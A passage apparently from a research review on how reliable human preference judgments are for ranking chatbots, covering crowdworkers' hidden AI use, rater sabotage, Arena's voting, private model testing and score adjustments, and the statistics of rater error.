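The classifier put the probability of being machine-written above 50% for 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) and at 98% or more for 15 (33%). The researchers had also recorded the workers' keystrokes, which the classifier didn't use. Five workers had typed their summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five summaries as human-written. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared little wording with the original abstract, it labelled ten as machine-written.

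The often-quoted range of 33% to 46% for AI use comes from using two cut-off points rather than from a margin of error. With only 46 summaries, the 95% confidence intervals together run from 20% to 61%. The researchers also chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, which probably made AI use more common than in most crowdwork.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up, found a similar rate on Prolific a month later. In one round, 31 workers left near-certain traces of AI use, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting in text from ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted it when asked. Surveys that ask workers about AI are therefore likely to underestimate its use.

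By the summer of 2025, the two platforms looked very different. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones that included open questions. They flagged anyone who admitted using AI, pasted an answer to every open question, or both copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere.

| Platform | Date | Task | Suspected AI use |
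|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | June 2023 | Summarising | 33% to 46% |
| Prolific | July 2023 | Summarising | 33% to 35% |
| Prolific | Summer 2025 | Survey | 8% |
| Mechanical Turk | Summer 2025 | Survey | 84% |

The 8% is four people out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. The 84% may not describe 49 separate workers, because 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had nearly identical internet addresses. A few people running many accounts could have produced the 84%.

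The largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), measured AI use from workers' ChatGPT histories rather than inferring it from their writing. It matched the histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users who worked on Prolific to 712,930 submissions over about three years. It found that AI-assisted submissions were rare, that a small number of workers produced most of them, and that clients routinely approved them. The study may underestimate AI use because the histories would miss other chatbots, and workers who used AI for submissions may have been less willing to donate their histories. But as weekly ChatGPT users, the participants also had more opportunity to use AI than the average worker.

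That concentration is reassuring for a survey that takes one response from each of 500 people, but less so for preference data, where a few workers often supply most of the judgments. About 20 workers did so for Anthropic. If two or three of them had relied on a chatbot, it could have produced thousands of the labels.

### What researchers have noticed

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 said they had seen responses written with AI.

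This is the share of researchers who had ever noticed AI text, so it doesn't measure how many workers use AI. Researchers with more than five years' experience, who had probably run more studies, reported it more often (60%). Researchers who had encountered AI text were also more likely to answer a survey about it. Most of the 44 recognised AI by its writing style or by how quickly the worker finished, but both signs are unreliable. The participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, although the difference was not statistically significant.

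An AI agent can also complete a survey with no person involved. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Westwood as finding that such responses can pass the standard quality checks. So far, this form of fraud is uncommon. According to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, fully automated responses make up no more than 1% of the total on most platforms, and Xu and Malkin found none in their 2025 survey.

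### What raters say about their own work

Platform studies rarely cover the contractors whom AI developers hire through data firms. Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article on the news site 404 Media. Two said that colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted using it, saying they had "just needed a little boost", and shared what they presented as their own termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models and that it removes anyone it catches.

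An internal document told reviewers of contractors' work not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge by the overall pattern instead. They look for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Most of these signs appear in written feedback, so a contractor who asked a chatbot which answer to choose but wrote the comments without help would leave few of them.

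A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, said they sometimes chose at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. A deliberately wrong rating does more harm than a random one because it cancels out an honest rating instead of just diluting the others. Attention checks wouldn't reliably catch a saboteur, who has to read the answers to know which is worse and could answer the checks correctly.

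In an article excerpted on a forum by the user Infrapink, a worker for the training platform Outlier says he secretly used AI for his tasks and was then promoted to a job that included catching others who did the same. Monitoring software took screenshots of workers' desktops at random intervals, and he checked them for chatbots.

These accounts come from a handful of anonymous people, and those with a grievance may be the most willing to talk to a reporter. The accounts show that AI use and deliberate sabotage occur among paid raters, including on projects that forbid AI, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

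### Pay and deadlines

Workers paid by the task earn more per hour if they read less. Workers in the 2023 dialogue study earned 16 cents a choice, so someone who spent five seconds on each choice and still passed the attention checks would have made about $115 an hour, five times the average.

Hourly pay removes that incentive, but employers can still rush workers with deadlines. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarises a Bloomberg investigation into contractors who reviewed answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, for as little as $14 an hour. Bloomberg, as quoted by OSnews, describes convoluted instructions, deadlines as short as three minutes, and workers without specific expertise who had to assess answers about medication doses and state laws. Even the graduate students who rechecked Chatbot Arena's votes took three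 to five minutes per pair. A conscientious contractor with three minutes and no medical training could easily approve a wrong dose.

Pay also affects who does the rating. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that Outlier offered some European workers less than their national minimum wage. Rates elsewhere can be even lower, which makes a European account worth buying. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in accounts for Outlier, Prolific and similar companies. The buyer may rate carefully, but the age and country on file are someone else's, which would undermine comparisons between raters of different ages or countries.

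Low pay does not fully explain poor work. Peer and colleagues found the lowest data quality among Mechanical Turk workers who said that the site was their main source of income but that they spent only a few hours a week on it. Some of them may have depended on very small earnings, but the combination is odd enough that others may have answered the questions about income and hours at random too.

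### Why choices are harder to study than text

Almost every estimate of AI use depends on text the worker wrote or pasted. A preference judgment is often a single click, and a click for answer A looks the same whether a person or ChatGPT chose it. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about multiple-choice tasks in general, where responses have no wording or style for a detector to analyse.

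The rates of AI use on written tasks may not carry over to choices, because AI saves less time there. Pasting in a 100-word summary takes seconds, compared with several minutes to write one. Choosing between two short replies takes 25 seconds, hardly longer than copying both into a chatbot and waiting for its opinion. A lazy rater would save more time by guessing. AI becomes more tempting when the answers are long or technical, or when raters must justify their choice in writing, as many contractors must.

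Xu and Malkin found a little evidence that lazy workers guess. Their survey included a multiple-choice question about a paragraph participants had just read. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, but only 67% of suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of other participants. This gap proves little about AI use, since about 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk and nearly all the other participants came from Prolific. But the 15 or so suspected users who answered incorrectly probably hadn't asked a chatbot. They seem to have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves, although Xu and Malkin say they can't tell how participants answered the multiple-choice questions.

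That survey dates from 2025, and a chatbot built into the browser could make copying its choice as quick as guessing. To measure such copying directly, researchers would have to record raters' screens or match their chatbot histories to their preference judgments, as the Prolific study did for submissions in general.

### How AI help can raise agreement and lower validity

Random clicking lowers agreement, so repeat ratings can reveal it, but copying from a chatbot can raise agreement. If several raters ask the same chatbot about the same pair of answers, they will usually get the same verdict, even when it is wrong. A rater who asks again a week later will probably get that verdict again, so self-agreement will look high too.

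Suppose that five raters judge each pair independently and each picks the better answer 80% of the time. A chatbot picks it 85% of the time, and some of the raters simply copy its choice. With no ties, the results are:

| Raters who copy the chatbot | Average agreement between two raters | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 94% |
| Two of five | 73% | 92% |
| Three of five | 79% | 85% |
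| All five | 100% | 85% |

The chatbot in this example is more accurate than any individual rater, but the majority verdict gets worse when three of the five raters copy it. Independent raters make different mistakes, which a vote can correct, whereas the three who copy the chatbot all repeat its mistakes and outvote the other two. Agreement also rises, so a researcher who used agreement as a quality check would conclude that the data had improved.

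Real raters' mistakes are not fully independent, so the true loss would be smaller than in the table. But the written tasks show a similar pattern, with individual answers that are better but less varied. In the follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, summaries that the classifier flagged as AI-written kept more of the essential keywords than human ones (40% versus 31%) and were much more alike.

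In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave 410 crowdworkers labelling tasks with more than one reasonable answer and showed some of them a language model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make workers faster, but they did make them more confident. Workers followed the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. When the researchers used these labels to test language models, the models' scores rose significantly.

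The workers in that experiment openly received suggestions they hadn't asked for, so the effect may be larger or smaller for raters who secretly consult a chatbot. The last result still matters for chatbot evaluation, because many studies assess an LLM judge by how often it agrees with people. If some of those people got their choices from a similar model, the agreement rate will overstate how well the judge predicts human preferences.

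Raters who copy a chatbot's choices also add its biases to the data. Most of the LLM judges in Soumik's test favored Markdown far more than people did, so a developer whose raters relied on such models would see what looked like a strong human preference for headings and lists, though few people had expressed one.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues propose a way to look for copying from chatbots that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The researcher has a chatbot answer the same questions as the workers and groups the questions by the chatbot's answer. Within each group, the researcher compares how often two workers agree on the same question with how often their answers match across two different questions. Workers who think for themselves agree more on the same question, because they are responding to something specific in it. For workers who only copy the chatbot, the two rates are about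 equal. Of the methods Zhang, Pang and colleagues compared, this one gave the most consistent results, but they simulated the cheating, so the test doesn't show how many real raters copy. The method may also miss a rater who forms an opinion and then adjusts it to match the chatbot's.

Veselovsky and colleagues point out that using AI isn't always cheating. A rater who asks a chatbot whether buying bonds raises interest rates, then makes their own choice, may judge two answers on monetary policy better than a rater who guesses. Hosking and colleagues told their workers to look facts up, and a chatbot is now a common way to do that. But if every rater checks with the same chatbot, they may still all make the same mistakes, especially when a closely related model wrote one of the answers.

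## Observation of public voting sites

Visitors to a public voting site aren't paid to vote, so they can't make more money by skimming the answers or copying a chatbot's choice. They also have no particular reason to take care. Arena, known as LMArena until January 2026, calls its record of votes the world's largest dataset of human preferences.

Arena's ranking can mislead because visitors vote badly or because of how the site enters, labels and displays the models. More careful voters would help only with the first problem, since a model entered under a misleading name would get a misleading score even if every voter were an expert.

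### Who votes, and on what

On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. In June, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the whole site had over 10 million visitors a month and a total of more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Parts of the site have no voting, but visitors can also leave a comparison without choosing, and they may do so most often when neither answer stands out, whereas paid workers have to judge every pair.

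Arena describes its voters as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a public log of 1.8 million votes from 2023 and 2024. The log contains about 492,000 voter identifiers, an average of under four votes each. The most active 1% cast 22% of the votes on the models studied. A careless visitor therefore does far less damage than a careless worker in a dataset like Anthropic's, where a few people supplied most of the judgments. But three or four votes are too few to show whether someone votes carefully.

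Visitors write their own prompts. In the sample that Chen and colleagues used, 57% of votes were on prompts in English and 86% were on a single question with no follow-up. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that 5.5% of prompts are expert-level. Many visitors type the same popular prompts, and discarding the surplus copies removes about 10% of all votes.

Crowdworkers usually get instructions and attention checks, but Arena's visitors decide for themselves what "better" means, and the site mostly filters votes afterwards. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) lists the site's checks at the time, including bot detection, a daily vote limit per network address and a search for users with unusual voting patterns. In July 2025, Arena strengthened a filter for conversations in which the visitor tried to get the models to reveal their names.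 Two months later, it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns. This filter could catch someone who always picks the left-hand answer, but not an honest voter who believes a false answer.

Hiding the models' names until after the vote may encourage careless voting, because visitors who only want to learn the names can click any button to see them.

Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two models. It began counting these votes in May. The prompts are longer and harder than usual, but Arena found that voters were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Voters may have grown used to that company's style, or its models may have continued the conversation more smoothly. Arena estimates both effects and removes them when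 it calculates the scores.

### Careless votes and questions with no better answer

Zhao and colleagues tested how much careless voting could change the ranking. They took 55,000 published Arena votes on 64 models, treated them as correct, and replaced a share of them with random ones. The table shows the ranks of three models they picked arbitrarily:

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
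|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

When 10% of the votes were random, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. Random votes favour no model, so these two probably moved because neighbouring models had nearly equal scores and a small change was enough to reorder them. The three models were also rare in the data: fewer than 10% of the comparisons, or under 5,500, included any of them.

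The 10% is an assumption, because nobody knows what share of Arena's voters are careless. The original 55,000 votes must have included some careless ones, so the experiment measures the effect of adding more.

The rating of a model that has been on Arena for a long time should now be steadier. The text leaderboard averages up to about 43,000 votes per model, counting each vote once for each of the two models compared. New models' ratings can still be unsteady, because Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows a model onto the leaderboard after 1,000 votes. At 1,000 votes, the margin of error is roughly 20 points either way, and on 22 November 2026 the top ten models were within 26 points of each other. Since November 2025, Arena has shown a range of possible ranks next to each model's position.

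Hostile votes, which people cast to move a particular model up or down, change a ranking more than the same number of careless votes, because the hostile votes all push in the same direction.

Even careful voters can produce votes that look random. Zhao and colleagues had four computer science undergraduates compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students were interested in the subject, had unlimited time and could ask the researchers for help. They judged answers from four pairs of models, considering thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style separately. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 and averaged about 0.06.

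Four students are a small group, and some of the low kappas for GPT-4o against the much weaker GPT-3.5 might be due to choices that heavily favored one model. This is a less likely explanation for pairs of similar models, where agreement was just as poor. The students also did a different task from Arena's voters, who give one overall verdict. Zhao and colleagues expect agreement on an overall verdict to be no better, because voters must also decide how much each quality matters.

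They call votes on such questions "arbitrary" but don't want to discard them. If voters split evenly between two models' essays on education, that is useful information about the models. Such questions become a problem when they dominate the ranking and hide real differences elsewhere, for example in programming.

Careless votes are also hard to find because they look the same as arbitrary ones in the record. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's, since people agree more about models than about single answers. This could work for the most active voters, but someone who has voted four times has no meaningful ranking to compare.

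### Voters who become harder to please

Arena's visitors can also reject both answers, and they did so more often over time. To find out whether the models or the voters had changed, Chen and colleagues kept only votes on models with fixed versions, such as dated OpenAI releases and models whose weights anyone can download. That left 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

When the same two unchanged models were compared over time, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and averaged 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

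Voters did not get worse at telling the models apart in 2024. The stronger model won 66.5% of the votes that favoured one answer, with no upward or downward trend. Its share changed by at most 1.9 points in either direction over seven months (95% confidence interval), while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by up to 9.4 points, though few people were voting then.

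The score gap between two models can change even when voters' preferences between them don't. Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, the same as a tie. Suppose the stronger model always wins two-thirds of the decisive votes, but decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, about the drop in 2024. Its win rate then falls from 62% to 59%, and its lead shrinks from 83 Elo points to 66, though it stays ahead.

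The most obvious alternative explanation is that people asked harder questions in 2024. The log includes labels for each prompt's language, difficulty and subject but not its text, so Chen and colleagues couldn't compare identical questions. Adjusting for the labels hardly changed the trend, and among easy single questions in English it was still 1.30 points a month. The trend also persisted in periods between changes to the website's design, for pairs of downloadable models, and for pairs of companies' dated releases.

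Rejections might also have risen because sceptics replaced early enthusiasts. To test this, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month, and found that rejections within the same identifier rose by 1.90 points a month. The rise was 2.30 points a month in a smaller set of 11,642 votes, in which the same identifier judged the same two models more than a month apart. Newcomers also became stricter, as the chance that a person's first vote was a rejection rose by 1.25 points a month.

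However, the identifiers come from network addresses, so people in a household or university may share one, and someone who moves between home and work may have two. Some of the change "within a voter" could therefore come from new people at an old address. If all of it did, the trend within identifiers should be close to the 1.25 points for newcomers. It is clearly higher, which suggests that individuals did become stricter, although people who return to the site may differ from those who vote once.

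By August 2024, a typical model on the site would have beaten a typical one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, yet visitors rejected both answers about as often as before, in 20.6% of comparisons compared with 19.4%. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters raised their standards or became better at spotting flaws. They ruled out a quick contrast effect, since seeing a strong model's answer in one comparison didn't make a voter harsher in the next. A slow adjustment to better AI fits the data, but so would anything else that grew steadily over the same months.

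Researchers can correct for the drift by using fixed reference models. If rejections of the reference pairs rise from 15% to 25% while rejections in one model's own comparisons rise from 15% to 28% over the same period, the general drift accounts for ten of the 13 points, and only three need an explanation specific to that model. Chen and colleagues tested this correction on 18 unchanged models, using only pairs that didn't include the model being corrected. Before the correction, rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and 17 of the models appeared to be getting significantly worse. Afterwards, the average rise was 0.19 points a month.

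Developers who train on labels such as "acceptable" have the same problem, because an answer that voters accepted in 2023 might have failed in 2024. Choices between two answers were much more stable.

### Private tests and the best of several scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of how Arena enters and samples models. It uses about two million comparisons and records of the leaderboard, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than rivals'.

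Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. Singh and colleagues identified 27 such models that Meta tested in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested between January and March. A developer could see the scores privately and publish only its best model.

Picking the highest of several scores overstates quality even if every vote is honest, because each score depends partly on chance, and chance probably raised the highest one. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between.

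Arena replied that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer that can choose to publish the higher score benefits from that noise. The main disagreement is over the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, objects that these numbers depend entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

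Arena's estimate is reasonable for identical models. With 3,000 votes, the margin of error is 10 to 12 points, so the best of 50 equally good models would score 11 to 14 points too high on average. The margins in Cohere's experiment were about 20 points, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high. Fresh votes remove this advantage because the winner's luck in the earlier votes doesn't affect them.

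Variants are seldom identical, though. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, both finalists in the company's own tests, which scored 1059 and 1097. If part of that gap reflects voters' real preferences, fresh votes won't remove it. Arena sees this as an advantage because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This does help users who want what Arena's voters want, but a developer with 27 attempts can find the variant that best suits those voters and overtake a developer whose models are slightly better but who entered only one.

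The two sides also dispute whether the practice was secret. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site at the time, had published a policy in March 2024 that allowed anonymous tests and private results. The policy described testing "an unreleased model" but didn't state explicitly that a developer could enter many versions at once. In its reply, Arena said that every developer had the same access and promised to make clear that developers could test several variants. But Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs, which may not have known that they could ask.

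### A model under a misleading name

In April 2025, Meta's entry on Arena was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. It differed from the version the public could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and had not interpreted the rules as Arena expected. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version to the site and changed its policy.

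The voters may have made no mistake, since they may have liked the customised version's answers more than the others they were shown. But a developer who chose the downloadable model because of that score would have relied on votes for a different model.

Under Arena's current policy, a company that wants a score published before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two versions turn out to differ.

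### Unequal sampling

Arena also decides how often each model appears. Singh and colleagues found that individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the peak for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Arena answered that it shows the best models more often, whoever built them, to make the site more enjoyable. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, mentions extra sampling for new and leading models.

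The dispute over how much of the data went to open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues report 8.9% for "fully open-source" models, while Arena reports 40.9% for "open models". Arena's figure includes models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download but whose training data and code are not fully public. Singh and colleagues count those separately, at 29.7%, which brings their combined share to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

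Showing a model more often narrows the margin of error on its score but doesn't by itself raise the score. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to votes on frequently shown models so that they don't dominate the calculation.

The extra data may help a developer more than the extra votes. A developer that serves its own model through an online interface sees every prompt Arena's visitors send to it and can train on those prompts. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced 70% of a model's training examples with Arena data. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of 500 prompts similar to Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that an LLM judge grades Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't show for certain how people would vote. The objection is fair, but a gain mostly limited to Arena-style prompts is still what one would expect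 if training on a site's data mainly teaches a model to do well on that site.

Arena also retires models. Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing, while the official list of retired models had 47. Retiring models can distort scores because Bradley–Terry scores link models through shared opponents. If a model from 2024 never meets one from 2025, their relative positions depend on a chain of other comparisons, and people may have been asking different questions when they made the earlier ones.

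Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score, limit private variants to perhaps three at a time, retire open and closed models at equal rates, sample models according to statistical need, and list all retired models. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. Since September 2025, it has also marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. But under its current policy, Arena still shares the results of unreleased variants only with their developer and sets no fixed limit on how many a company may test.

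Arena has a stake in these rules too. It began selling evaluations to AI developers in September 2025, so some of its customers are companies whose models it ranks. Angelopoulos reported in June 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $100 million.

### Adjusting scores for style

Experiments that change one feature of an answer show that length and layout can win votes. Arena can't rewrite its visitors' answers, so Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adjust for style statistically. Their method, introduced in August 2024, adds four features to the Bradley–Terry calculation: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. With length alone, the calculation for models A and B is:

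Expected lead of A = A's score − B's score + s × (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

Here s is the effect of length, which the calculation estimates from the votes at the same time as the models' scores. Dividing by the combined length makes the difference in length relative, so 20 extra words count much more when the other answer has 20 words than when it has 500.

If s is 100 points and two equally strong models write answers of 600 and 200 words, the length term is 100 × 400 ÷ 800, or 50 points. This gives the longer answer an expected win rate of 57%. The method attributes those 50 points to length, so the two models get equal scores.

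When Li and colleagues first applied the adjustment for style, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. The size of these effects can vary with the task. In August 2025, Arena turned the adjustment off by default for answers based on web searches, after noticing that style had different effects there.

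The adjustment for length doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail. If a model usually writes 200 words but uses 400 when a problem needs a worked solution, voters may prefer the longer answer because it is better, but the calculation still attributes their preference to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say randomised trials would be needed to separate the effect of padding from that of useful detail.

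The style adjustment also misses any feature outside the four it counts. For example, two answers of the same length and layout can differ in confidence or flattery. The adjustment doesn't remove credit for false statements that voters failed to notice, either.

In July 2026, Arena acknowledged that its votes may not reflect factual accuracy, because checking claims is slow, and added an optional ranking that takes accuracy into account. Automated search agents check claims from a sample of answers, and their results make up a quarter of the combined score. The agents judged 87% of the claims in the text arena to be true. An average answer contains about five claims. Roughly half of the answers with that many claims would contain a false claim if errors were spread evenly, and fewer would if errors cluster in bad answers.

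Accuracy scores and vote scores were only weakly related, so a model's position on the ordinary leaderboard is a poor guide to whether its statements are true. Anthropic's models generally did better with voters, while OpenAI's newest models did better on facts. The weak relation doesn't measure how often voters were fooled, because the agents' verdicts can also be wrong and a model can score well on accuracy by saying very little.

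### Predicting votes before people cast them

Collecting enough votes to score a new model takes days. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which predicts a score in under an hour. It uses a reward model trained on millions of past votes.

AutoEval takes a real prompt and two answers from the site, and replaces one of the answers with one written by the new model. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference between the scores into a probability, such as a 70% chance that a voter would prefer the new answer. Arena adds these predicted votes to the human votes for other models and calculates the ranking as usual. Once the new model has enough human votes, they replace the predicted ones.

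To test the system, Arena trained the reward model on votes cast through April 2026 and predicted scores for models released later. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation above 0.98. Models that range from small ones to the best are fairly easy to put in rough order, so the results for pairs of models are more informative. AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15.

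The predictions are accurate enough to tell whether a new model belongs near the top, but not which model leads, because on 22 November 2026 adjacent models in the top ten were at most eight points apart. These results come only from Arena, which sells evaluations and benefits if developers trust the predictions.

A model that predicted the votes perfectly would reproduce their flaws. If visitors prefer a long answer with a hidden error, a reward model trained on their votes will also score that answer higher. The model may also become less accurate as preferences change, and Arena says that keeping up with them requires recent votes as well as old ones.

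AutoEval could also make private selection easier. Arena suggests that developers use it to pick the most promising models from a large pool before testing them with people. A company could then compare hundreds of variants in the time it once took to test a few. Fresh human votes would expose a variant that scored well only with the reward model, but not one whose errors most voters also miss.

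## Calculations and simulations: how rater error changes a win rate

If raters pick the worse answer one time in five, the better model will usually still come out ahead, but its lead will look smaller, so a study will need far more comparisons to detect it. Mistakes that favour one model are worse, because they can put the weaker model ahead however many ratings a researcher collects. Researchers can calculate the size of both effects with simple arithmetic if there are no ties and one answer in each pair is better.

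### Random error

Let w be model A's true win rate, the share of pairs in which its answer is the better one, and let e be the chance that a rater picks the worse answer, whichever model wrote it. Model A gets a vote when its answer is better and the rater is right, or when its answer is worse and the rater is wrong:

Observed win rate = w × (1 − e) + (1 − w) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × w

If model A's true win rate (w) is 60% and raters pick the wrong answer 20% of the time (e = 0.2), the observed win rate is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 56%. Model A's lead over 50% shrinks from ten percentage points to six, because random error multiplies the lead by 1 − 2e. When e is 0.5, raters are choosing at random, and the observed win rate is 50% whatever the value of w.

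A smaller lead is harder to tell from chance. Researchers commonly use a test that would find a difference between two equal models only 5% of the time, and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. That second figure is the study's power. For an observed win rate p, the number of comparisons needed is about:

Comparisons = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

With perfect raters, the measured win rate p is 60% and the study needs 194 independent comparisons. If raters are wrong a fifth of the time, p falls to 56% and the study needs about 540. The number of comparisons needed is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − 2e)², where e is the raters' error rate. This factor is 2.8 when e is 0.2 and 25 when e is 0.4.

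A researcher who knows e can reverse the formula and turn 56% back into 60%. This gives a better estimate of the size of the lead, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence that a lead exists, because the correction increases the margin of error by the same proportion as the lead. With 540 comparisons, the margin grows from about four points to seven.

### Estimating the error rate from agreement

Without an answer key, researchers can't observe e directly, but they can estimate it from agreement. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

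Agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

With e at 0.2, this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. The table works backwards from agreement rates in the range that repeat ratings have found, for a true win rate of 60%:

| Agreement | Error rate | Observed win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.28 | 54.5% | 980 |
| 68% | 0.20 | 56.0% | 540 |
| 73% | 0.16 | 56.8% | 420 |
| 81% | 0.11 | 57.9% | 310 |
| 100% | 0 | 60.0% | 194 |

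These figures assume that all pairs are equally hard, that all raters are equally accurate and that their mistakes are independent, so one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. None of these assumptions is quite true. If some pairs are obvious and others are impossible to judge, 68% agreement is compatible with an error rate as high as 0.32. In that extreme case, raters would guess at random on 64% of the pairs and always be right on the rest. The observed win rate would fall to 53.6%, and the study would need about 1,500 comparisons.

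The formula also counts differences in taste as errors and misses mistakes that raters share. It has a second solution, e = 0.8, which gives the same 68% agreement, so the agreement rate alone can't show whether raters usually choose the better answer or the worse one.

### Bias towards one model

In controlled experiments, longer answers sometimes beat better ones. Suppose that model A writes the longer answers, and that in 15% of comparisons raters choose the longer answer regardless of quality. In the other 85% they judge perfectly:

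Observed win rate = 0.15 + 0.85 × w

If A's answer is better in only 45% of pairs, its observed win rate is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.45, or about 53%. The weaker model appears to win, and it would do so with any true win rate above 41%. The next table shows what happens as the study grows:

| Comparisons | Likely range of the observed win rate (95%) | Chance of finding A significantly better |
|---|---|---|
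| 200 | 46% to 60% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 50% to 56% | 54% |
| 5,000 | 52% to 55% | over 99% |

A study with 200 comparisons would probably be inconclusive, while one with 5,000 would almost certainly identify the wrong winner, with a margin of error of just over one point. The margin of error covers only how much the result would vary if researchers repeated the study with new ratings. It leaves out the bias towards longer answers, because the new raters would share it.

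Random error makes the bias more damaging. If raters also get a fifth of the remaining 85% wrong, A's observed win rate rises from 53% to 55%. These mistakes pull A's win rate in that 85% towards 50% but don't affect the other 15%, so A now appears to win whenever its true win rate is above 35%.

Even a slight lean shared by raters limits what a large study can show. Lee (2026) calculated in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that detecting a true win rate of 55% with 90% power takes 1,051 independent judgments. If any two judgments have a correlation of 0.0001, it takes 1,174. If the correlation is 0.001, no number is enough, because the judgments can never carry more information than 1,000 independent ones. A shared lean that is typically 1.6 percentage points, in either direction, would produce a correlation of 0.001.

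Lee presents this as a deliberately pessimistic case and finds almost no correlation between Arena votes on the same prompt. But that check can't rule out a bias shared by all voters, because it only measures whether votes on the same prompt are more alike than votes on different prompts.

### Several raters for each pair

A majority of three is wrong when at least two of the three raters are wrong:

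Error rate of the majority = 3 × e² × (1 − e) + e³

With e at 0.2, this is 0.096 + 0.008, or 0.104, so the vote cuts the error rate almost in half.

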